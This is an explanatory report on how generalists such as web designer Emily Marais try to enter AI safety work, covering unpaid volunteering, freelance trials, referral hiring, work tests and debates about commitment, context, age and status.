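Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, looked for contracts at a conference and offered her services directly to organisations. In June 2026, after about six months of courses, career advice and unpaid projects, she got her first offer of paid work in AI safety. She described the move in two EA Forum posts that month, which drew dozens of replies from people trying to make the same move or to hire people who were.

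### Six months before the first offer

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) traces her interest in AI safety to late 2025, when she was worried about what AI was doing to web design. An algorithm recommended her a video about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. She read more and took an introductory course on effective altruism, and by the end of the course she had decided to work on AI safety. Her concerns included extreme concentration of power and "lock-in", in which a bad state of affairs becomes permanent.

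She started by volunteering, and approached AISafety.com, a website that lists the field's resources, and the International AI Governance Alliance (IAIGA), a Geneva nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty on AI and runs a petition. She also booked calls with two career advice services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. The advisers told her that the field needed her skills, although she seldom saw jobs that called for them on job boards. They encouraged her to put the volunteer work first and take a course on AI safety.

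Marais ran user research for AISafety.com and led a redesign of its events page, which she planned to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She also redid IAIGA's branding and whole website, cut the site's hosting costs, and set up a database for the petition's signatures. She kept some commercial clients to support herself, but says she treated paid work like a side project for six months.

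Around the start of June she went to EA Global London, a conference for the effective altruism movement. People there told her she was on the right track and should now make herself more visible and signal her commitment. She redesigned her portfolio, completed a short BlueDot course and applied for the longer *AGI Strategy* course. She had promising leads but no contract when she published her first post on 9 June, and then found an offer in her email.

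In *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, Marais (2026) reports the offer but doesn't name the organisation or give the fee. She writes that organisations can try a freelancer for a couple of days. If the offer was for a job that short, it replaced very little of the income she had given up.

### Who pays for unpaid work

AISafety.com probably couldn't have afforded to pay Marais. On its *About us* page, the team puts its funding at about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers do the rest of the work. Marais doesn't say how many hours she worked, but at $50 an hour, ten hours a week for six months would have cost $13,000 across the two projects.

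In *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the AISafety.com team announced separate, properly designed pages for events and training, with details such as entry requirements and stipends. The announcement credits nobody by name, but this appears to be the redesign that Marais led. The team continued to look for unpaid designers. *AISafety.com hackathon 2026* invited volunteers to spend four days in Blackpool that September, with free food and lodging. The work for designers included user research and mock-ups.

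It is less clear what Marais gained from the volunteer projects. Her commercial portfolio should already have shown that she could design a website, so the projects mainly added evidence of commitment, some knowledge of the field and a few contacts. They may have led to the offer, but so may the conference, the BlueDot course or the new portfolio, all of which came shortly before it. A designer who had gone straight to the conference with a commercial portfolio might have got the same offer months earlier, but one case isn't enough to tell.

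Marais's main complaint is that starting out takes far too much effort. As a freelancer she was used to working without a roadmap, and she doubts that many people with useful skills will get as far as she did. She had also heard "whispers of exploitation" from others trying to enter the field. People are frightened about AI, they have to work for free to get paid work, and the field expects them to make sacrifices for the cause. She doesn't object to any of these on its own, but thinks that together they let organisations take advantage of people. Her warning about incentives is sensible, but she gives no examples, so it isn't evidence that any organisation has behaved badly.

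Karen Alston, who had followed a similar path, asked in reply whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate in a field that relies on a small pool of donors. But being willing to take an insecure job is different from being able to live on reduced pay for six months, which depends largely on savings or someone else's salary.

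*New talent is coming to AI safety*, the follow-up to the small interview study of generalists, provides some wider evidence for Alston's worry. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field. Three said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships, and seven had reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. One had met high barriers even when offering to volunteer. Most of the 18 came through publicity for the first study, which may have attracted people with frustrations to report. The results also don't separate those who had completed the move from those still trying.

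### The advice to write publicly

People repeatedly advised Marais to start writing in public, because it shows commitment, initiative and clear thinking about the field's problems. She thought this made sense for someone who wanted a communications job but was a poor use of time for, say, an operations specialist.

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought applicants should clearly show success at the work they want to do for a living, which usually doesn't involve writing. He acknowledged that success is hard to show in some jobs. A recruiter, for example, can't easily put a good hiring round in a portfolio, so writing about recruiting may be one of the better ways to demonstrate the skill.

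Much like West, the hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people with a strong record, from either years of work or a few impressive projects, who could start with little help. BlueDot turned their answers into four illustrative profiles, none of which describes a designer. The communications lead has a public profile and the research lead has publications, but the engineer only needs to have built good software in demanding conditions.

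The same managers also wanted applicants to be able to explain why AI risk mattered to them. An essay is an easy way to do that, which is probably why the advice to write is so common, but an employer can't judge from it whether the author can design a website. Marais's post got her a reply from a hiring manager and several offers to compare notes. It can't have led to her first paid offer, which was already in her inbox when she published it.

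### Shortage or competition

A commenter, DW11, who works in communications, thought Marais's experience counted against the claimed shortage of generalists. DW11 argued that if demand were that high, nobody would have to work for free for months to get a job. DW11 compared AI safety to publishing, which is famously competitive, and said people should at least specify that the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists.

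Marais's case is weaker evidence for this than it looks. She reports no rejected job applications, and no employer told her to volunteer first. She was selling web design, while Kairos and Constellation were mainly short of people such as programme managers and chiefs of staff. AISafety.com evidently had work for a designer, but it may not have had the money to pay one a salary.

Some of the other replies are harder to explain away. Leonie W had been looking for an operations job at a high-impact organisation for more than six months. Cathy Bogaart had over 20 years' experience in communications and had worked for AI safety organisations. People had told her the field needed her skills, but she had seen no sign of the bottleneck. She added that this could be good news if it meant the field was already well staffed.

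Another commenter, Denis, suggested that staff encourage newcomers sincerely because the applicants they know best are their own colleagues, all of whom were hired. The thread has the opposite bias, since someone who found a job in a month had little reason to reply to a post about how hard it is to find one. The comments are therefore no guide to how often people fail, but they do show that some experienced people answered the call for generalists and found no one to hire them.

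DW11 also asked why a web designer should have to prove commitment at all. A safety programme has reason to worry that a researcher it trains will go on to make AI more powerful, but a designer or HR manager who leaves poses much less risk. Marais thought employers were more interested in whether people knew the field and could communicate with those in it. Mark Aiken, who had met many people in her position on BlueDot courses, thought employers also wanted believers. DW11 agreed that knowing a field was different from believing in it. In their own job, they understood the product and the people involved, but didn't think much of the product and would probably leave for a better offer.

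Web design seems closer to "hard ops" than to "soft ops", so by Topaz and colleagues' reasoning, a good designer shouldn't need months of preparation. A short briefing from the client would cover most of what they need to know for an events page.

West found DW11's suggestion hard to act on because he was unsure how to advertise for highly skilled generalists. He thought "senior" would put off talented young people. Inviting anyone who can do the work mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, while requiring past experience excludes people who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names works, but then he never hires outside his circle. Aiken proposed "specialist", with a more precise job description, so that people without the right experience could rule themselves out.

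### Freelance work as a trial

To get around some of this, Marais's second post suggests that an organisation that is unsure about someone could pay them for a few days' work, a smaller version of the part-time contracts that hiring managers recommended to 80,000 Hours. The organisation would risk losing the fee and getting mediocre work, and a freelancer who did well would have something to show other clients. In several conversations at the London conference, someone who needed a job done suggested trying a small project with her. She doubts she would have had an offer by then if she had been looking for a full-time post.

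Josh Davidoff, who works for a foundation outside effective altruism, replied that this works much better for tasks with a clear end and a clear standard of quality, such as web design, research memos, tidying a database, and extra help with events or a rush of grant proposals. Even these tasks can lead to deeper problems. A freelancer documenting how an organisation approves grants may discover that two managers disagree about who decides, and may keep quiet for fear of overstepping, where a permanent employee would have reason to sort it out.

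He also thought a trial costs more than the fee, because someone has to define the task, write down the background and check the result. Suppose a two-day design job costs $800 at $50 an hour. If a manager on $145,000 a year, or about $70 an hour, spends a day and a half on it, that time costs the organisation another $840. Bad work roughly doubles the bill, because someone has to notice the problem, find a replacement and pay again. Organisations will sometimes get bad work, because they can't sensibly vet a freelancer for a two-day job as thoroughly as they vet an employee.

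The trial still costs little compared with a bad hire, since three months' salary for a generalist at the bottom of Kairos's range is about $26,000. But a small project is a good test only if it resembles the eventual job. Marais could redesign one page and show a client nearly everything it needed to know about her as a designer. A candidate for chief of staff who tidies a database shows that they are careful, but not that they can be trusted to decide what the chief executive should work on next. Employers therefore learn least from freelance projects about the people they say are hardest to hire.

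Longer part-time arrangements may suit those jobs better. Bec Cutter is a "fractional" chief financial officer in Australia, meaning she works part-time for organisations that don't need a full-time one. She prefers regular monthly work to projects because it takes time to get to know a client. She found her clients through personal contacts, and they cared that she shared their values and had taken courses on effective altruism or AI safety. However, her paid work in the movement was for an organisation outside AI, and her role at an AI safety organisation was as a volunteer board member.

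Bogaart was already freelancing too, and found that suitable jobs were "few and far between". She worried most about not getting paid, which she said does happen. A freelancer can't easily find out whether a small client is solvent, and taking one to court is slow and may not recover the full amount. As a contractor in Canada, she also can't claim employment insurance. An organisation that hires a freelancer to reduce its own risk passes much of that risk to the freelancer.

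Some organisations already buy generalist work this way, including the two that argued generalists were scarce. Kairos advertised a part-time remote contract on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board for a software engineer to build a shared database of job candidates for AI safety organisations. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* role offered flexible work assessing more than 10,000 applications through interviews, code reviews and reference calls. Both jobs resemble tasks on Davidoff's list.

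### Freelancing For Good and the proposed directory

Freelancing For Good, founded by Maja Nenadov Webster, already had a directory for this kind of work before Marais's post. It combines a Slack community, a job board and a list of vetted freelancers that organisations can search by skill, cause and availability. When it introduced itself on the EA Forum, apparently in mid-2025, it had more than 400 members and was gaining 10 to 15 a week. It hoped to reach 1,000 by December, which would have taken 40 to 60 weeks at that rate.

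Organisations use the directory for free, and freelancers pay a small membership fee, with subsidies and a money-back guarantee. Freelancing For Good chose this model to avoid depending on grants. Its one funding application had failed, and volunteers had done much of the work. The fee may discourage people who aren't serious, but freelancers pay it before they have earned anything. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of freelancers who had found work through the directory.

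A commenter who expected to need a freelancer soon asked under the announcement what they would gain over using general sites such as Upwork or Fiverr. Cutter later gave a plausible answer, that clients want someone who understands the mission and won't waste their money. But she hadn't heard of Freelancing For Good until she read Marais's post, even though she had looked for that kind of service when she started out.

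Webster told Marais that several EA organisations had never considered using freelancers to get more done. Marais suggested a directory specifically for AI safety, a channel for advertising small jobs, and a starter pack with contract templates and guides to defining a project. She also proposed a pilot in which a few organisations would each commit to one freelance project and report how it went.

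Ronan Kennedy replied that sites like Upwork had already solved the practical problems of payment and scope, and that nervous organisations would ignore a new directory unless someone addressed their fears first. On 3 July Marais agreed that she needed to test whether organisations would use it rather than rely on their enthusiasm, but she wasn't sure how. Her pilot looks like the best way to find out, because an organisation has to spend money to take part. Marais's EA Forum profile showed no sign of a pilot or a directory by 13 November 2026, though she may have pursued the idea elsewhere.

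## How organisations choose people for these roles

AI safety organisations fill many salaried jobs through personal contacts, which is also how Bec Cutter found her freelance clients. In the small interview study of generalists, four participants said they mostly hired through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. A departing employee might suggest a successor, or a manager might remember someone from a conference. BlueDot Impact called the way into these jobs "largely informal" in the invitation to its May panel.

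The two people who ran that study were trying to get such jobs themselves. One had managed operations at architecture and IT firms, and the other had led technology teams and taught computing. They acknowledge that they began with an idea for a training programme for generalists, which gave them a reason to find a gap it could fill. They used an AI to sort their transcripts into themes, then checked the results by hand.

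Nobody knows how many jobs employers fill without advertising them. One community builder, who had talked to dozens of professionals trying to enter the field, guessed 30% to 50% of paid roles. Someone who replied guessed above 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. If the senior estimate is roughly right, experienced people who only answer advertisements miss most of the jobs at their level.

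METR gave applicants a sample task and Gray Swan recruits from its rankings, so both could choose people they didn't know based on their work. A similar task is harder to design for a chief of staff.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

MATS Research offers an explanation for the reliance on referrals, based on its 23 interviews, which were mostly about technical jobs.

Senior researchers can supervise only a few people, so an organisation whose senior staff are already busy can't train a beginner or rescue a weak hire, even if it can pay the salary. It looks for people who can work almost alone from the start, and wants strong evidence that they can. The best evidence comes from someone who has worked with the applicant and whose judgement the employer trusts. Ordinary academic references are little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference is worth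 much more if it comes from a mentor the employer knows, who has supervised 12 fellows and ranks the applicant first among them.

Fellowships lead to jobs partly because they let a future employer, or someone the employer trusts, watch a person work for about three months. Some interviewees wanted longer, because three months may not show whether a fellow is independent or just works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, so that they could assess four or five times as many people. Even for a four-week trial, someone with a permanent job would probably have to use up a year's holiday or resign.

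MATS Research also proposes that mentors rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as research judgement, speed, communication and independence. That would help fellows who don't have well-connected friends, but not people who never got a fellowship. MATS runs one of the best-known fellowships, so it has an interest in its conclusion that fellowships are valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, relies heavily on MATS and on staff at Coefficient Giving, and warns that this may bias its account.

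Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more staff but couldn't get the posts approved internally. Interviewees also expected AI to raise the standard beginners must meet. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed software badly, while junior engineers often accept the design and leave others to rewrite the software later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

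The supervision explanation fits beginners much better than experienced outsiders. A head of operations with 15 years' experience should need little supervision and could supervise others. If supervision were the whole problem, organisations would be competing for such people. Instead, participants in the generalist study described researchers who had become managers out of a sense of duty. At one organisation, people without a background in operations were running operations, and others had to correct their work and train them.

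### Fear of the wrong hire

Another possible explanation is that employers worry more about hiring the wrong person than about leaving a job empty. For *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the same pair interviewed seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs, as well as the 18 experienced professionals. One of the professionals went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. This was more than the candidate would expect for a higher-level job in another industry. Seven of the 18 thought employers were too cautious, and the study includes accounts of employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

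Dismissing someone is unpleasant in any small organisation. According to the community builder, it can also worry funders, who may see it as a sign of bad management.

However, leaders' estimates suggest that an empty post is expensive. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average answer was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. The averages for not filling the post at all were about three times as high, at $272,000 and $1.45 million. By these figures, an organisation that has a good second choice and keeps looking for months is probably making a mistake.

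The figures are very rough. Respondents found the questions difficult, their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few large answers can pull up an average. Many respondents also worked for organisations that aren't specifically about AI. More importantly, the figures concern a good second choice, whereas employers fear a bad hire. The survey had no question about the harm done by appointing someone who offends a major funder or has to leave after six months.

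### Applications in the age of AI

Written applications used to give unknown candidates a way to stand out. Participants in the generalist study said that applications no longer reliably show whether someone can think clearly, because applicants can get AI to write them. The number of applications is also a poor measure of interest, since people can now apply for jobs they barely want. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reading them all would take 56 hours at five minutes each. At 30 seconds per CV, a figure one interviewee mentioned, it would take less than six hours, but a reader could hardly learn much about an unfamiliar career in 30 seconds.

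Hiring teams described AI-generated applications as a growing problem. Some candidates also sent CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be believable. One recruiter found on calls that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Employers who can't trust the documents have another reason to ask colleagues to recommend candidates.

Work tests are the obvious alternative. Most employers in the generalist study relied on them for operations jobs, though they disagreed on other matters. But the tests can be badly designed. One candidate reported being tested on skills that were not the main focus of the job description.

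Some evidence suggests that work trials pick up things a CV doesn't. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in its trials. Someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting sensible priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. This is a good argument for testing candidates and gives employers some reason to be wary of a long CV.

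Applicants put in much of the time that hiring takes. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives an example in which 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, a total of 2,000 hours, all but four of them spent by people who don't get the job. Even if 90% of the applications are careless AI output, the other 50 people spend 200 hours in total, or five working weeks. Many are never told why they were rejected. At least one organisation has tried sending general feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes far less work than writing to each person.

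### Commitment, knowledge and skill

Employers also disagree about what to look for. Mission alignment and context, meaning knowledge of the field, don't always go together. A nurse who has just read about AI risk and wants to devote her career to it is committed but knows little about the field. A sceptical journalist who has covered AI safety for years may know the field well without being committed to the mission.

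Some participants in the generalist study put commitment to the mission first, because they thought they could teach a committed person about the field but couldn't make someone care. Others put professional skill first. They argued that anyone willing to take an obscure job on a modest salary must already be committed, so testing for commitment mostly drives away good people. This argument is weaker for employers like Kairos, whose salaries are high for nonprofit work.

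A candidate who lacks context can easily look uncommitted. Five people involved in hiring described screening for values with questions that depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes candidates had attended or whether they knew the vocabulary. The nurse would do badly on those questions, while someone who had spent two years attending EA conferences without caring much about AI could do well.

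Interviewers can ask about ideas instead of jargon. One hiring manager at a small AI governance group didn't mind if applicants had never heard the phrase "takeoff speed", which refers to how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The manager wanted them to understand the idea, to have thought seriously about the risk and to believe that powerful AI might come fairly soon.

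The generalist study gives an example as evidence that experienced outsiders can learn the context quickly. An organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. According to the interviewee, this person learned what they needed within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and people are more likely to mention a hire like this if it went well.

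Chris Leong, who used to run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, doubted that anyone could learn the field so fast without a lot of individual mentoring, which he thought nobody provided. He worried most about what happens after the first job. An organisation that hires someone with little grasp of strategy must either limit how far they can be promoted, which causes resentment, or let them make decisions they don't understand. Another organisation might also hire them for a job that doesn't suit them. He thought people could learn a short summary of the field's competing views and wrongly believe they understood them, as he once had. He said he had little management experience and that his largest team was two part-timers, a contractor and an intern.

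Both sides may be right about different jobs. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, said that a former venture capitalist would have useful skills for grantmaking but would need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies, and that this can take much longer than learning the main ideas. The community builder thought context mattered less in operations, communications and information security than in field-building, fundraising and senior management. Participants in the generalist study disagreed even about one job, research manager. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle in the role, and another thought seniority mattered more.

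People who think context is harder to learn than professional skill would expect experienced outsiders to run projects well but choose the wrong ones. Those who think skill is harder to learn would expect insiders to choose good projects and run them badly. Organisations could test this by comparing the two groups' decisions over their first year, using judges who don't know who made each one. The comparison would have to cover people in the same kind of job. It would also have to include some outsiders whom employers would normally have rejected, because otherwise the results would only cover outsiders who had already impressed an employer.

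*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a choice employers face between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. It reports that a grantmaker in AI governance thought it was usually better to hire someone young and let them learn. In the grantmaker's view, too much is lost when a senior person leaves another AI safety job, and experienced people from outside don't always work out. Critics had complained that grantmakers had little experience of political advocacy. The grantmaker replied that advocates learn less from experience than people think, because they rarely find out which of their actions worked.

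The point about advocates is fair, but it applies equally to a young grantmaker. If people in the field can't tell what worked, someone who funds them will have trouble learning it too. According to the review, the grantmaker had also started the job early in their career. The case for hiring young people is stronger in roles where they can see the results of their decisions within a few months, such as running events or training programmes.

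### Experienced outsiders

Many experienced people have done relevant work that AI safety employers don't recognise. Three organisations in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the community, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One person with ten years in product management was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another tried describing their career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or skill.

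A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, replied that several people had told her that former government staff were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. She disagreed, saying that public health workers constantly have to make decisions about new problems without enough information or money. Employers who prefer startup experience may be looking for this ability, but they wouldn't see it on her CV unless they knew what her job involved.

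Field-building is another example. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that, apart from EA organisers, almost no groups of candidates have field-building experience from outside AI safety. A commenter found this astounding and pointed to the environmental movement. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is over 130 years old and has about four million members and chapters across the country. Labour, religious and public health movements also employ organisers. The review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't call themselves field-builders and no network brings them together. A recruiter could search for "organiser" or "chapter director" instead, and an employer could ask candidates whether they would care about AI risk.

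Some older applicants suspect that their age counts against them. One commenter said he had often met people in EA who assumed that older colleagues would be closed-minded and hard to work with. The community builder thought that, for senior jobs requiring a lot of context, employers would rather have a less experienced insider than risk arguing about priorities with an older newcomer. He thought they would assume, because of the newcomer's age, that the newcomer would be harder to persuade.

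In a 2024 survey of 2,078 people in the EA movement, the median age was 31, up from 25 ten years earlier. Recent joiners were about 28 on average when they first got involved. These figures suggest that an employer who hires mostly through friends will meet few people over 50. They don't show that employers discriminate by age, because the movement has long recruited at universities and a young community will produce young applicants. To find out whether age itself matters, organisations would have to compare how older and younger applicants with similar qualifications fare.

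Older people may also drop out before they apply. In *Where are the older people in our movement*, someone who discovered EA at 40 and is now 50 writes that many people their age don't feel very welcome in a younger group. The writer could make the move only because they had a lot of free time. Someone who had just turned 50, perhaps the same person, told the commenter who complained of ageism that they hadn't experienced it. They had needed to learn how younger people in the community communicate, but found this much like changing fields.

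### The status of work outside research

Bentancour Garin, commenting on the claimed shortage of generalists, argued that research has status and a clear identity, while generalists are harder to classify and so get less credit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a similar argument about leaders. The chief executive of an ordinary company has more money, status and visibility than the specialists, but in AI safety, the review argues, someone who founds or runs an organisation often takes on more risk and responsibility than a technical researcher for no extra reward.

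Leaders don't seem to look down on the skills these roles need. When Rethink Priorities asked EA leaders which skills would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years, leadership and strategy scored highest, at 6.8 out of 7. Management also scored well, and many technical skills scored lower. But leaders may rate a skill highly because they are short of it rather than because they admire the people who have it.

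It isn't clear that nonprofits pay researchers more than other staff. Kairos's pay range for heads of programmes goes up to $270,000, close to the $276,000 that METR offered its best-paid research engineers in 2025. AI companies can pay researchers much more.

It is hard to tell whether status affects who applies. In the 2024 survey of the movement, 18.5% of people named research as their main career path to impact, and roughly half as many named building organisations. That could reflect prestige, but people may also enjoy research more. The gap is also small compared with the difference in the number of jobs, since AI safety probably has at least five researchers for every person in other work. If people in AI safety have similar preferences, more people may hope to build organisations than to do research, relative to the number already doing each kind of work.

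The survey covers every cause in effective altruism, so this is only suggestive. But one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, so it doesn't lack applicants in general. Low status could still deter people who already know the field and could choose research instead. Most university organisers, for example, still plan to become researchers. Asking fellows why they turned down management jobs would test this better than counting applications.

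### Does a difficult route select good people?

The generalist study considers the possibility that the difficult route into these jobs doesn't need fixing, because it may weed out people who would do badly. The jobs often involve working alone, with unclear instructions and no guarantee of success, and someone who gets through a confusing and competitive job search has shown that they can cope with such conditions.

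This is probably partly true, especially for founders and the first few employees of a new organisation. But the search also favours people with savings, friends in the field and the right passport. Marais got through six months of searching partly because she had commercial clients to support her. One interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* pointed out that people with the extreme independence that employers seem to want may not be looking for a job. Five of the 18 professionals had started building something of their own instead, and three more were considering it.

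Employers can't tell how well the hiring system selects people by looking at their own staff, because they don't see how many good candidates it turns away. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict their performance only moderately well. Where hundreds apply for one post, some rejected candidates would almost certainly have done better than the person hired.

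Some employers have all the candidates they need, like the small research organisation that filled its operations post through a referral. In *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler*, someone at another AI safety organisation reports that a recent hiring round drew very many qualified people, and that it had to turn down some who were both exceptionally talented and exceptionally persistent. The commenter doesn't name the job, so it may have been in research.

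A referral solves the problem for only one employer, and only until the person hired leaves. One participant in the generalist study had joined a six-year-old organisation that kept no record of how it made decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. An outsider would find a job like that especially hard because they wouldn't know whom to ask. Written procedures would make it less risky to hire from outside, and someone with years of operations experience would know how to write them.
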